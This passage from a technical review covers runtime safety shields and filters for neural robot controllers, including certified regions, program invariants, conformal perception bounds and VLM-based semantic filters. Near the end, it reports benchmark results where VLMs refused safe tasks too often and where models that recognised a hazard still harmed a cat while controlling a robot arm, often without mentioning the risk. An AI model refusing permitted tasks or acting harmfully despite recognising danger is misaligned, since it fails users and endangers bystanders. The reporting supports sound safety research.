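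The faults also appeared in a separate measurement, in which the unshielded policies collided at rates of 0.21% to 0.62%. If these are percentages of runs, a policy with a 0.33% collision rate would have about a 72% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

A shield that checked every action removed the collisions. It changed at most 11% of the actions, but it made the policies take 31 to 40 times as long to run. The table compares this shield with the guided shield for five policies in each environment. In the second environment, Mapless Navigation, a robot finds its way using seven lidar readings.

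| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Running time with the full shield | 31 to 40 times the original | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Running time with the guided shield | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Steps on which the guided shield ran | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |

For Particle World, the analysis before deployment took about two hours per policy on a computer cluster, nearly all of it in step 2.

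Looking up the boxes takes time too. One Mapless Navigation policy needed its shield on only 1.3% of steps but still took 1.6 times as long as without a wrapper. Corsi and colleagues left the formula from step 4 out of the timed runs because it was slightly slower to search than the list of boxes, though it was expected to be faster.

The slowdowns also depend on the size of the network. The Particle World policies have only two hidden layers of 16 nodes each, so even a policy that takes 40 times as long to run may be fast enough for a real robot. The same shield would slow a large network by a much smaller factor. In the example of the robot and the wall, the full safety check is one line of arithmetic, so looking up a box first would save no time.

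In Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped step 2 to shorten the analysis, so the certified region there rests on sampling alone and its guarantee is only probabilistic. Even a formal check can leave a gap, depending on how engineers write the query. The agent takes the action its network scores highest, but the queries typically counted a violation only if an unsafe action won by a given margin. A box could therefore pass and still contain inputs where an unsafe action wins by less than that margin.

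Unlike the proof of an ordinary shield, a certified region is valid only for the weights that were verified. If engineers retrain the network and keep the old region, the shield will stay off in places where the new network may be unsafe, so they have to repeat the analysis after every update.

### A small safety network behind a large controller

Existing verifiers cannot analyse a whole vision-language-action model. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) therefore divides the policy in two. In its framework, FEARL, a large controller condenses the camera image and the instruction into 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small safety network with two layers of 32 nodes takes these numbers and readings from simple sensors, such as lidar distances or the robot's position, and chooses the action. Engineers then have to analyse only the small network.

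The numbers in the summary need no predefined meaning, so the property must hold for every summary the controller could send. If the robot is too close to the wall to accelerate safely, the safety network must not make it accelerate, whether the controller interpreted the instruction correctly or hallucinated. Limiting the numbers to between −1 and 1 bounds the space of possible summaries, which the analysis requires.

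The safety network is part of the learned policy, and training does not make it safe everywhere. FEARL therefore adds a shield, which acts only when the input lies outside the certified region and the chosen action is unsafe. Corsi, Kim and Fox tested the combination in three simulated environments, one of them with two different controllers.

| Task and controller | Certified volume | Success without → with shield | Violations without → with shield | Actions replaced |
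|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.74% |

The shield removed every violation. In three of the four cases it had little effect on the success rate, but with the vision-language-action model, success fell by almost 12 percentage points. This policy had a larger certified volume than the custom policy for the same task, yet the shield replaced its actions about nine times as often. Since the violation rate without the shield was only 2.7%, most of the lost successes probably came from runs that would have ended safely anyway.

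The indoor rules may be part of the reason. They forbid driving forwards past an obstacle that is within 0.2 m on one side, even if the way ahead is clear. When obstacles are within 0.2 m on both sides, the rules forbid turning left, turning right and driving forwards, which are the robot's only actions, so neither a network nor a shield can obey them. The robot with the stack of boxes had a similar problem, because its requirements were easy to meet separately but hard to meet together.

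### What the certified volume says

Corsi, Kim and Fox prove three bounds that link the certified volume to the behaviour of the shielded policy. Let C and U be the certified and uncertified shares of the input space, ρ the largest unsafe share that the analysis allows within the certified region, and T the number of steps in a run. Let k be the policy's peak density, which is the ratio of how often the robot visits its most common inputs to how often it would visit them if it spread its time evenly over the whole space. This ratio is at least 1.

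```
rate of safety violations         ≤  ρ × k × C
share of steps outside the region ≤  k × U
loss of reward                    ≤  T × k × U × highest possible reward per run
```

The first bound uses the peak density of the shielded policy and holds at the confidence level of the sampling. The other two use the peak density of the unshielded policy. All three use the fact that the time a robot spends in any part of the space is at most k times that part's volume.

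For the custom indoor controller, C is 78.9%, U is 21.1% and ρ is 0.5%. With k = 1, violations could occur on at most 0.4% of steps, and at most 21% of steps could fall outside the region. With k = 5, the first limit rises to 2% and the second exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. The true k is probably far higher, because this controller indicates the target with a code with only three possible values, which concentrates its summaries in a tiny part of the available space.

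The third bound is looser still. With 500 steps per run and k = 1, it allows this policy to lose up to 105 times the highest possible reward. Corsi, Kim and Fox use the bound to explain why the shield reduced success so little, but a limit this high cannot explain why success fell by only 1.8 points, and the measured replacement rates are better evidence.

Volume can also mislead because it includes inputs at which nothing could go wrong. The outdoor rules apply only within 2 m of the edge of a 16 m arena, and only when the robot is facing roughly towards or away from that edge. They forbid no action in three quarters of all combinations of position and heading, so any network is safe there. A robot that always drove forwards would obey the rules in 87.5% of the space, more than the 82.7% certified for the trained policy, but would eventually drive out of the arena. Engineers therefore need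 to know how much of the restricted part of the space the certificate covers, and how often the robot goes there.

The certificates come from an extended version of ε-ProVe, used without a complete verifier. With a stated confidence of 99.99%, at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. The property covers every possible summary, but the program tests it on random ones. In the Playground task, the safety network has 66 inputs, 64 of them from the summary, and the program halves a box at most 20 times. Most of the summary's dimensions therefore stay uncut in any one box, and the samples can easily miss a small unsafe region.

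Corsi, Kim and Fox also moved a variant of the indoor policy to a physical robot without retraining it. In a small trial, the robot had no collisions over 18 episodes with the shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it. The success rate was 61.1% in both cases. In one run the position tracker failed, but the robot still avoided the obstacles because the shield depends only on lidar.

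For this robot, the researchers shortened the analysis by drawing 100 samples per box instead of 3,500. They state with 97.6% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. The formula for ε-ProVe does not support that bound, since a box that is 0.5% unsafe passes 100 random samples 61% of the time. At 97.6% confidence, 100 samples can rule out only an unsafe share above 3.7%, even for a single box. The certificate also covers only the inputs the network receives. When a lidar beam returns no reading, the robot's software records 3 m of free space, so if the lidar misses an obstacle, the network's input may fall in the certified region, where the shield is off.

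### Deriving the shield from the policy

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, search for a much simpler program that imitates the network, then prove that program safe instead of analysing the network itself. The program serves as the fallback controller, as in a Simplex switch, but nobody has to design it by hand.

One of the paper's examples is an inverted pendulum, which a motor has to keep upright. Its state is its angle η and angular velocity ω, and the program has the form θ₁η + θ₂ω. A random search adjusts θ₁ and θ₂ to keep the program's commands close to the network's in simulation, with a large penalty for unsafe states. The search produced −12.05η − 5.87ω. A solver then looks for a barrier certificate, here with the signs reversed. This is a polynomial E that is positive in every unsafe state, at most zero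 in every starting state, and never rises while the program is in control. For the robot and the wall, the program could be the constant command −1 and E could be the negative of the margin, v²/2 − d. During operation, the wrapper lets the network's command through only if E is at most zero in the predicted next state.

One simple program often cannot cover every starting state. If the proof fails, the method tries again with a smaller set of starting states around one chosen point. It then picks a state that the resulting invariant does not cover and looks for another program that works from there. For the Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, the method found two linear programs but could not prove either one safe from every starting state. Their invariants together cover every starting state, so a combined program that chooses between the two is safe. The search is not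 guaranteed to end, but it succeeded for all 15 systems that Zhu and colleagues tried.

With a limit of 30° on the pendulum's swing, the network alone failed in 41 of 1,000 simulated runs. The shield prevented all 41 failures by changing 414 of five million decisions. Across the 15 systems, shielding increased running time by 2% to 21%. The worst case was an oscillator with 18 state variables. Its network failed in 371 runs, and its shield intervened 93,703 times. About three quarters of those interventions prevented an unsafe decision.

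Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the simple program could replace the network altogether. The program was safe but slower in every system. It took an average of 1,913 steps to settle a pole balanced on a cart, compared with 681 for the shielded network.

How often the shield intervenes depends partly on the polynomial's degree. For the pendulum, no degree-two polynomial worked within two hours. A degree-four polynomial gave 40,542 interventions, and a degree-eight one gave 30,787. For a simulated car, going from degree four to degree eight reduced interventions by only 4%, while the extra running time rose from 7% to 27%.

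Because the proof concerns the program, engineers can build a new shield for an old network when conditions change. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, a network trained on the lighter one failed in 77 of 1,000 runs. A new shield prevented these failures and took less than ten minutes to compute, whereas training such a network takes at least 25 minutes.

The proof's motion model approximates motion with Euler's method, which treats the rates of change as constant during each step. Suppose the robot is 12.2 m from the wall, moving towards it at 4 m/s, and the network outputs full acceleration for half a second. Euler's method predicts that the robot will then be 10.2 m from the wall at 4.5 m/s. It needs 10.125 m to stop from that speed, so the command passes. But the robot actually gains speed during the step and ends up 10.075 m from the wall, so even with full braking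 it hits the wall at about 0.3 m/s. Zhu and colleagues used steps of 0.01 seconds, which makes the error much smaller, and they note that more precise methods exist.

### Cheaper shields with a weaker proof

Evaluating polynomials at every step takes time and memory. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) replaces them in a system called Aegis. Aegis first estimates a linear model of the machine, then computes a linear fallback. To verify the fallback, it finds all the states from which the fallback would never break the safety limits in that model. If this set does not contain every starting state, Aegis adjusts the fallback and checks again.

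The switching rule compares the network's command with the one the fallback would give, and the fallback takes over if they differ by more than a threshold. The rule uses no polynomial or prediction. Aegis chooses the threshold by running simulations with different values and looking for one that causes no violations and few unnecessary interventions. For one pendulum, the threshold is about 0.22.

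| Average over eight simulated systems | Shields from Zhu and colleagues | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation, out of 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra running time | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Extra memory | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |
| Interventions | 473 | 313 |
| Time to compute the shield | 337 s | 112 s |

These gains come with a weaker guarantee. Aegis proves that the fallback is safe if it is in control from the start, but not that the switching rule hands control to it in time. Suppose the robot is 8 m from the wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s, the fallback commands −1 and the network commands −0.8. The difference is 0.2, so with a threshold of 0.22 the network would keep control. If it kept commanding −0.8, the robot would hit the wall at about 1.8 m/s. A check on the predicted state would have rejected the first such command.

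The choice of threshold also affects safety in practice. When Shi and colleagues replaced the tuned thresholds with random ones, an average of 117 runs in 1,000 had violations, more than the 79 for the networks without any shield. Even with tuned thresholds, shielding slowed the systems down. The networks alone took 13.3 steps on average to settle, the Aegis shields alone took 25.1, and the two together took 23.6.

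### What each method proves

| | Guided shielding | Program with an invariant | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the analysis | The trained network | A simple program and a motion model | A linear fallback and a linear model |
| What engineers learn about the network | Where its own actions are safe | Nothing | Nothing |
| Check during operation | Is the input in the certified region? | Would the next state be in the invariant? | Is the command close to the fallback's? |
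| Is the combined system proved safe? | Yes, with a complete verifier, a sound shield and the right property | Yes, within the motion model | No, the threshold rests on simulation |
| After retraining the network | Repeat the analysis | Keep the shield | Tune the threshold again |

If engineers mainly want a safe machine, the program with an invariant is usually the better choice. It treats the network as a black box, so the network's size hardly matters and the proof still holds after retraining. The difficulty is that the solver needs a model of the machine's motion and a polynomial invariant that fits. Guided shielding makes more sense when a proved shield already exists but is too slow to run at every step, or when engineers want to know before deployment where the policy will depend on its shield. The invariant doesn't show this, because it is the same however often the network needs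 correcting.

FEARL is the direct successor of guided shielding. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) also pairs a safe set with a fallback policy, but it builds both from data rather than from a trained network. The set can grow while the system learns. Each enlarged set must first pass a test on fresh data, because a set tends to look safer than it is on the data used to choose it. If the system leaves the accepted set, the run ends or restarts, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but not with a physical robot.

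Engineers could also combine the two approaches. The invariant of a simple program would supply the long-term property that the region analysis needs, and a verifier could then look for the inputs at which the network never leaves the invariant. For the robot, the verifier would check each box against d ≥ v²/2 after the next half-second, as in the example at the start of this section. However, it would have to analyse the network and the motion model together, which so far works only for small systems.

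## Protecting a system whose perception is learned

The wrappers described so far compare the robot's state with a safe set and take that state as given. Suppose the robot now estimates its distance from the wall with a neural network that processes camera images. The network outputs 10 m, the speed is 4 m/s, and the filter will hold its next command for half a second. As before, the filter calculates that coasting is just safe, which is correct for a distance of 10 m. But if the wall is really 9 m away, the robot will be 7 m from it at the next update, and even under full braking it will hit the wall at about 1.4 m/s.

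If engineers know that the network never overestimates the distance by more than 1 m, they can subtract 1 m from every reading. The margin then falls from 2 m to 1 m, and the filter's condition becomes

1 − (1 + u)(2 + u/8) ≥ 0.

The largest safe acceleration drops from 0 to about −0.48 m/s², so the robot has to brake at roughly half strength instead of coasting. This is easy to calculate, but the figure of 1 m is much harder to justify because nobody can check the network on every image the camera might take.

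### Bounding the error from data

*Conformal prediction* turns a sample of past errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose engineers make 99 test drives, pick one moment at random from each and record how far the network overestimated the distance. They sort the 99 errors, and the 95th smallest is the bound for 95% confidence. In general, with N errors and a confidence level c, the bound is the kth smallest error, where k is (N + 1) × c rounded up.

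The proof assumes only that the new error and the old ones are *exchangeable*, meaning they are equally likely to come in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the others. It requires no information about the network or the distribution of its errors. Higher confidence takes more data, and a 99.9% bound requires at least 999 drives.

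The guarantee covers one new reading taken under the same conditions as the test drives, and the 95% is an average over all such readings. A network that is always right in open corridors and always wrong in front of glass doors can therefore meet it, as long as glass doors account for less than 5% of readings. In a building with more glass doors, the errors are no longer exchangeable with those from the test drives, so the guarantee no longer holds, and there is no warning unless something else detects the change.

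A drive also consists of many readings, and successive errors in one drive are not exchangeable, because they tend to grow or shrink together as the robot moves. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a whole drive as one data point. A crude way to cover a drive of 50 readings with 95% confidence is to require 99.9% at each reading, so that the 50 failure rates of 0.1% add up to 5%. With 999 drives, the bound at each moment is then the largest error that any drive produced at that moment, which is usually far larger than necessary. Other methods set one bound for the whole drive and loosen it at the moments when errors tend to be large.

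Geng and colleagues divide the states into regions instead, because errors often depend more on where the machine is than on how long it has been running. A genetic algorithm chooses the regions, and each gets its own error bound. In a simulated task where a network reads a car's position from blurred images, using seven regions made the computed sets of possible states 21% smaller than the best time-based bounds did, but took about five times as much computing time. For a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar, the proven clearance from the walls rose only slightly, from about 20 to 21 cm. In both tasks, about 95% or more of the test runs stayed within the regional bounds, as intended. However, the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs, so the result does not cover new kinds of blur that appear in operation.

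Regional bounds depend on the true state, which isn't available to the wrapper. The wrapper can still use them by determining which true states could have produced the reading. Suppose the robot's network overestimates by at most 0.2 m when the wall is within 5 m, and by at most 1 m when it is further away. A wall within 5 m can produce a reading of at most 5.2 m, so a reading of 5.5 m means the wall is more than 5 m away. With a uniform bound of 1 m, the wall could have been as close as 4.5 m. Zheng and colleagues propose writing bounds of this kind into the contract between the perception component and the rest of the system. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), which presented the first version of the method, already called them an "interface".

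For a shield with finitely many states, a set of possible states serves the purpose of an error bound. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) adjust a network so that it outputs a set that contains the true state with a chosen probability. The shield then permits only actions that are safe in every state of the set, as it did with the sensor that reported cells in pairs. They tested this on a simulated robot that steers along a taxiway, with 15 states and three actions. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.5% made the sets larger, so the robot left the taxiway less often but more often reached a point where the shield permitted no action. At 95%, the robot failed less often and finished more often than with a shield that took the network's best guess as true. At the higher settings, it got stuck so often that it finished less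 often.

The paper does not claim a full guarantee even for single actions. The calibration images show the robot in random positions, but in operation the shield and the controller determine where it goes, so the images it encounters differ from those used for calibration. The paper suggests collecting new images with the shielded robot, recalibrating and repeating, but leaves open whether this would establish the guarantee.

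### Working out which errors matter

An error bound limits only the size of errors, and a small error can be more dangerous than a large one. Outputting 20 m when the wall is 12 m away may be harmless, while outputting 10.1 m when it is 9.9 m away can cause a crash. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) leaves the network out of the analysis and computes the conditions its outputs must meet for the rest of the system to stay safe.

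Suppose the robot is moving at 4 m/s, and its controller coasts for half a second if the reading is at least 10 m and brakes fully otherwise. If the true distance is 10 m or more, both commands are safe, so any reading is acceptable. If the true distance is between 8 and 10 m, the robot has to brake, so the reading must be below 10 m, whether it is 9.9 m or zero. This requirement on the readings is called the *weakest assumption*, because a network keeps the robot in the safe set if and only if it meets the requirement.

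For a finite model, a program can find the assumption automatically.

1. Model the controller and the machine, and let the perception output be anything at all at every step.
2. Mark every violation of the safety requirement as an error. Then work backwards, marking each state from which the machine can reach an error before the network produces another output.
3. Hide whatever the monitor will be unable to observe, and merge the states it can then no longer tell apart. A merged state that contains an error counts as an error.
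4. Delete the errors. The sequences of outputs that remain are the assumption.

This is much like the safety game, with the perception network as the player that must avoid the unsafe states. Păsăreanu and colleagues first check that the system is safe with perfect perception, because if it isn't, the fault is in the controller.

One example is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and point no more than 35° away from it. The coarsest model divides position into left, centre and right, and heading into left, straight and right, which gives nine possible outputs. If the aircraft is on the right and pointing further right, three of the nine outputs are acceptable in the analysis. Only one of them is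 correct, but all three make the controller turn left. Engineers can use labelled images to test the network against rules like this, and Boeing uses the rules to help write the network's requirements.

A monitor cannot apply such a rule directly, because the rule refers to the aircraft's true position, which the aircraft does not know and uses the network to estimate. Step 3 therefore hides the true position and keeps only conditions on the sequence of outputs. For TaxiNet, the resulting monitor has seven states and is computed from a 99-state model in less than a tenth of a second. With 303 possible outputs instead of nine, the monitor has 301 states and takes 82 seconds to compute.

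The monitor can detect dangerously wrong outputs from the outputs alone because the model has a known starting position and gives every command one definite effect. Each output triggers a known command, so the monitor can add up the moves to work out where the aircraft is. In effect, it navigates by dead reckoning and compares the result with the camera. Its seven states are the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach.

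Wind and uneven tarmac affect a real aircraft, so the model would have to allow several outcomes for each command. The monitor would then have to check every position the aircraft might have reached, and it would reject more sequences. In the worst case, no condition on the outputs alone would guarantee safety, and the monitor would reject every sequence.

Even without wind, the monitor stops the aircraft often. Păsăreanu and colleagues added the network's measured error rates to the model. The monitored aircraft never left the taxiway, but the probability that the monitor had stopped it approached 1 as the run grew longer. This probability rose more slowly with a more accurate network. The guarantee is strong, but it is useful mainly for machines that can safely stop at any moment.

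### Guards on single readings

A guard checks one reading at a time and does not need a model of the machine. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018), an early proposal, proposes deriving the guard from a proof. The method groups training inputs that lie close together and share a label, draws a region around each group, and uses a verifier to check that the network gives that label everywhere in the region. Each proved region can then serve as a contract in the proof of the whole system. During operation, the guard detects inputs outside the proved regions and triggers a fail-safe action.

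For the ACAS Xu networks, this produced 177 regions. In 125 of them the network never gives a wrong label, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular wrong label. These results assume that every input in a region should have the same label as the training inputs there, so the verifier shows that the network is consistent but not that it is correct.

ACAS Xu has five inputs, while a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million values. A small region around one training image contains little besides slightly altered copies of that image, so a guard that accepted only images within such regions would probably reject nearly every new photograph. Guards for cameras therefore tend to rely on statistical signs of trouble.

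*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) adds a guard of this kind to TaxiNet. The guard checks the network's last layers for patterns of activity that accompanied errors of more than 1 m or 5° in earlier data. If it finds one, the system takes another picture. After a set number of consecutive failed checks, the system aborts.

To estimate the effect on the whole system, they replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities, which they measured on 11,108 images. The part for the heading looks like this.

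| True heading | Images | Output "left" | Output "straight" | Output "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A model checker then combined the table with models of the controller and the aircraft to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far. The method works for a network of any size, since the table's size depends only on the number of possible outputs.

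The guard accepted 82.1% of the images. The share with the right heading band was 76.0% among accepted images, compared with 70.0% among all images, and the share with the right position band was 65.8%, compared with 62.4%. These figures imply that the guard rejected about a third of the wrong headings and 11% of the correct ones. Even so, the calculated probability of an accident fell, and the probability of aborting was very small.

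Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals, because error rates measured on 11,108 images are only estimates of the true rates. The intervals were tighter with the guard, but the calculation could not go past four steps within two hours.

These figures assume that conditions stay the same and each reading is an independent draw from the table. For example, an aircraft heading straight gets the output "left" 30% of the time. If these errors are independent, the probability of five in a row is about 0.3%, and the controller can usually correct one mistake before the next. But if low sun causes the error, the next four images will probably show the same sun, and five errors in a row may be nearly as likely as one.

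### What a guard costs

Suppose the robot's guard accepts 90% of readings and the robot aborts after three rejections in a row. If the readings are independent, the chance of an abort is 0.1³, or 0.1%, per cycle. Over 1,000 cycles, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. At two cycles per second, 1,000 cycles take a little over eight minutes of driving.

Allowing five rejections would reduce the figure to 1%, but the robot keeps moving while it waits for a good reading. With ten readings per second and a speed of 4 m/s, it covers 1.2 m during three readings and 2 m during five, and the wrapper has to add that distance to its margin. The TaxiNet model doesn't include this distance because its aircraft doesn't move between repeated readings.

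Consecutive images are not independent, which changes the chance of an abort both per cycle and per trip. In an extreme case, the guard rejects every reading on the 10% of trips that the robot makes into low sun, so taking another picture never helps on those trips, and it accepts every reading on the others. It still accepts 90% of readings overall, but the chance of an abort in a randomly chosen cycle rises from 0.1% to 10%, while the share of trips that end in an abort falls from 63% to 10%.

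Engineers can learn almost nothing from the acceptance rate alone about how often the machine will stop. They need recordings of complete trips, sorted by the conditions that cause rejections, and they should count aborts per trip. Readings that the guard accepts also call for caution, because three matching images taken within a third of a second are barely better evidence than one. A second reading is stronger evidence if it comes from a sensor that fails for different reasons.

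### Checking the network against other sensors

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes another taxiing demonstration, in which the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace took this approach. A neural network again steers by the centre line. Separate monitors estimate how far the aircraft is from the line, using conventional algorithms that engineers can verify.

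| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up measured velocity | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by its edges | When GPS is missing or less accurate, and to correct the GPS position |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration | When both others are missing |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | To help the system resume after it has slowed or stopped |

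Each of the first three has a weakness that another covers. An inertial estimate drifts quickly (a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² grows to a position error of 8 m in 40 seconds), so it can only bridge short gaps. The vision monitor doesn't drift, but it uses camera images, as the network does, so glare could mislead both at once.

The wrapper can command normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Going slowly shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids many unnecessary stops on a runway. The parts that choose the monitor and the command are small, and the engineers generated them, along with a proof of their correctness, from formal specifications.

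To provoke failures, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), which reports the demonstration, presents this as evidence that the architecture can tolerate defects in the network. However, the demonstration tested only a few chosen defects and gave no failure rate.

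Cofer asks whether the monitors and the backup can be simpler than the network they check. On a taxiway they can, because a painted line and a GPS position are enough to determine whether the aircraft is safe, but not every hazard can be checked this simply.

### Hazards that only a learned model can recognise

A glass near the edge of a table is a different kind of hazard. The robot may touch both the glass and the table, and its sensors can measure both, but it must not push the glass off the table. A wrapper can enforce that rule only after some part of the system has recognised the glass and the edge and inferred that a push could make the glass fall.

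*Semantic safety filters* leave this step to a language model or a vision-language model. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), a language model receives a labelled 3D map of a kitchen and infers, for example, that a cup of water should not pass above a laptop. A control barrier function then keeps the cup out of that space. *From Words to Safety* (2025) takes rules from a person's instructions and fits them into fixed templates so a filter can enforce them on a moving robot. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* trains a single filter that takes the instruction as an input, instead of using a chain of modules, but an engineer then has no explicit region to inspect.

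*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first checks whether the robot should do the task at all. Putting a metal cup in a microwave is dangerous whatever path the robot takes, so the system should refuse. For other tasks, the model identifies pairs of objects and a relation to avoid, such as the cup being above the laptop. The software locates the laptop with a depth camera, extends its shape upwards into a pillar and steers the cup around the pillar.

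They measured how often several models missed a hazard and how often they wrongly refused a task. Each model worked either from a written prompt alone or with a fixed set of functions for reporting hazards.

| Model | Hazards missed: prompt → functions | Wrong refusals: prompt → functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0% → 7.5% | 79.8% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9% → 60.3% | 25.6% → 9.3% |
| Gemini ER 2 | 13.2% → 41.5% | 0% → 0% |
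| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% → 23.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% → 23.6% | 10.9% → 0.8% |
| GPT-6 | 2.5% → 3.8% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3% → 10.8% | 0% → 1.6% |

The functions nearly eliminated wrong refusals in two of the three models that often refused wrongly, but four of the seven models missed more hazards when using them. Misses matter more for a wrapper, because a missed hazard produces no region for the filter to enforce. The system also observes the scene only once, before the robot moves, so it cannot react to a glass that someone puts down afterwards.

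*HazardArena* (2026) tested a simpler wrapper, in which a vision-language model allows or refuses each action. Given the image and the task text, a 7-billion-parameter model stopped 87% of the unsafe scenes and 15% of the safe ones. A 32-billion-parameter model stopped 83% and 14%. Given only the image, the smaller model refused everything. The larger one let the robot throw away valuables because it did not classify this as harmful.

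Newer models recognise hazards well when asked, but do not reliably act on what they recognise. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave twelve vision-language models control of a simulated robot arm in 91 household scenes where carrying out the instruction causes harm. Asked directly, ten of the twelve judged more than 87% of the instructions risky. When the models controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of the runs. GPT-6 Astra recognised the risk of closing a microwave door with a cat in the way. When it controlled the arm, it planned to avoid the cat, but closed the door and hit the cat. In about half of the harmful runs, the model never mentioned the hazard or the victim.

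This supports using a separate wrapper that checks for risk before the robot acts, even if the wrapper uses the same model. But the 87% was measured only on dangerous scenes, where a model that labeled everything risky would score 100%. Engineers also need to know how often the model raises false alarms in an ordinary kitchen.

The proof for any of these filters covers less than the proof for the wall. A barrier function can still guarantee that the cup stays out of the marked space if the motion model and measured positions are right, but not that the marked space contains the danger. Conformal prediction could in principle bound the rate of missed hazards, but only for scenes that resemble the calibration scenes, and homes contain far more combinations of objects than anyone can collect.

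Engineers can limit the damage from perception errors by letting the learned model adjust a geometric filter that works without it. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) uses a vision-language model only to set how early the filter reacts, which is α in the filter for the wall. The robot kept 0.405 m further from a person than from a harmless object of the same shape. The model takes 0.158 seconds on average to answer, so the filter, which updates every 0.017 seconds, uses the last value until a new one arrives. If the model mistakes a person for a box, the robot doesn't give the person the extra clearance, but the filter still works to prevent a collision.

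## Building the wrapper from data and checking its model in operation

The shields and filters described so far rely on supplied figures, such as braking at 1 m/s² or a slip on 10% of moves. Often nobody knows these figures in advance, so engineers have to estimate them from recorded motion, allow for errors in the estimates, and keep checking during operation that the figures still hold.

### From counts to intervals

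Suppose the robot on the grid is one cell from the wall at speed 1, and its learned controller would keep that speed. The robot reaches the wall without hitting it and can stop there if the wheels grip, but it collides if they slip. In 100 trials against a padded wall, the robot collided twice. The obvious estimate of the collision risk is 2%, so a shield with a 5% threshold would permit the move.

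But a riskier move could easily have produced the same count. Even if the true risk were 5%, about 12% of such batches would contain two collisions or fewer. *Hoeffding's inequality* turns the count into an interval. With n trials, the true probability lies within

η = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the observed share, except with probability at most δ. For 100 trials and δ = 5%, η is 13.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0 to 15.6%. A shield that has to be right for every value in the interval blocks the move, because the upper end is three times the threshold. If the robot kept colliding on 2% of trials, it would take 2,050 trials to bring the upper end down to 5%.

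Hoeffding's inequality is simple but loose for rare events. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, has an upper end of 7.0% for the same data. That is still too high to allow the move, but 250 trials with five collisions would lower it to 4.6%.

A complete model contains many probabilities, and the guarantee holds only if all their intervals are correct at once. The grid robot has 44 states, three actions and up to two outcomes per action, so its model has up to 264 transitions. Dividing the 5% chance of error equally among them gives Hoeffding intervals that extend 21.5 percentage points either side of the estimate after 100 trials. Narrowing that to 3 points would take about 5,150 trials of every action in every state, or roughly 680,000 moves. Engineers who assume that the floor is equally slippery everywhere can pool their data and need only 2,050 moves,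 but a single wet patch would make that assumption false.

To compute the shield, a program works backwards through the model as before, but for each action it uses the most dangerous probabilities that the intervals allow. Suppose a normal move has a probability of 80% to 95%, a one-cell slip 4% to 15%, and a two-cell slip 1% to 8%. The program starts with the lower ends, which add up to 85%, and assigns the remaining 15% to the worst outcomes first. The two-cell slip ends up with a probability of 8%, the one-cell slip 12%, and the normal move 80%.

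A shield that uses wide intervals still permits some moves. At 4 cells from the wall and speed 2, keeping the speed causes a collision only if the robot slips twice. The upper end of the interval for the probability of each slip is 15.6%, so the worst-case risk of collision is 2.4% and the shield permits the move. With the wider interval for the complete model, the risk is 5.5% and the shield blocks it.

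### A shield from a fixed dataset

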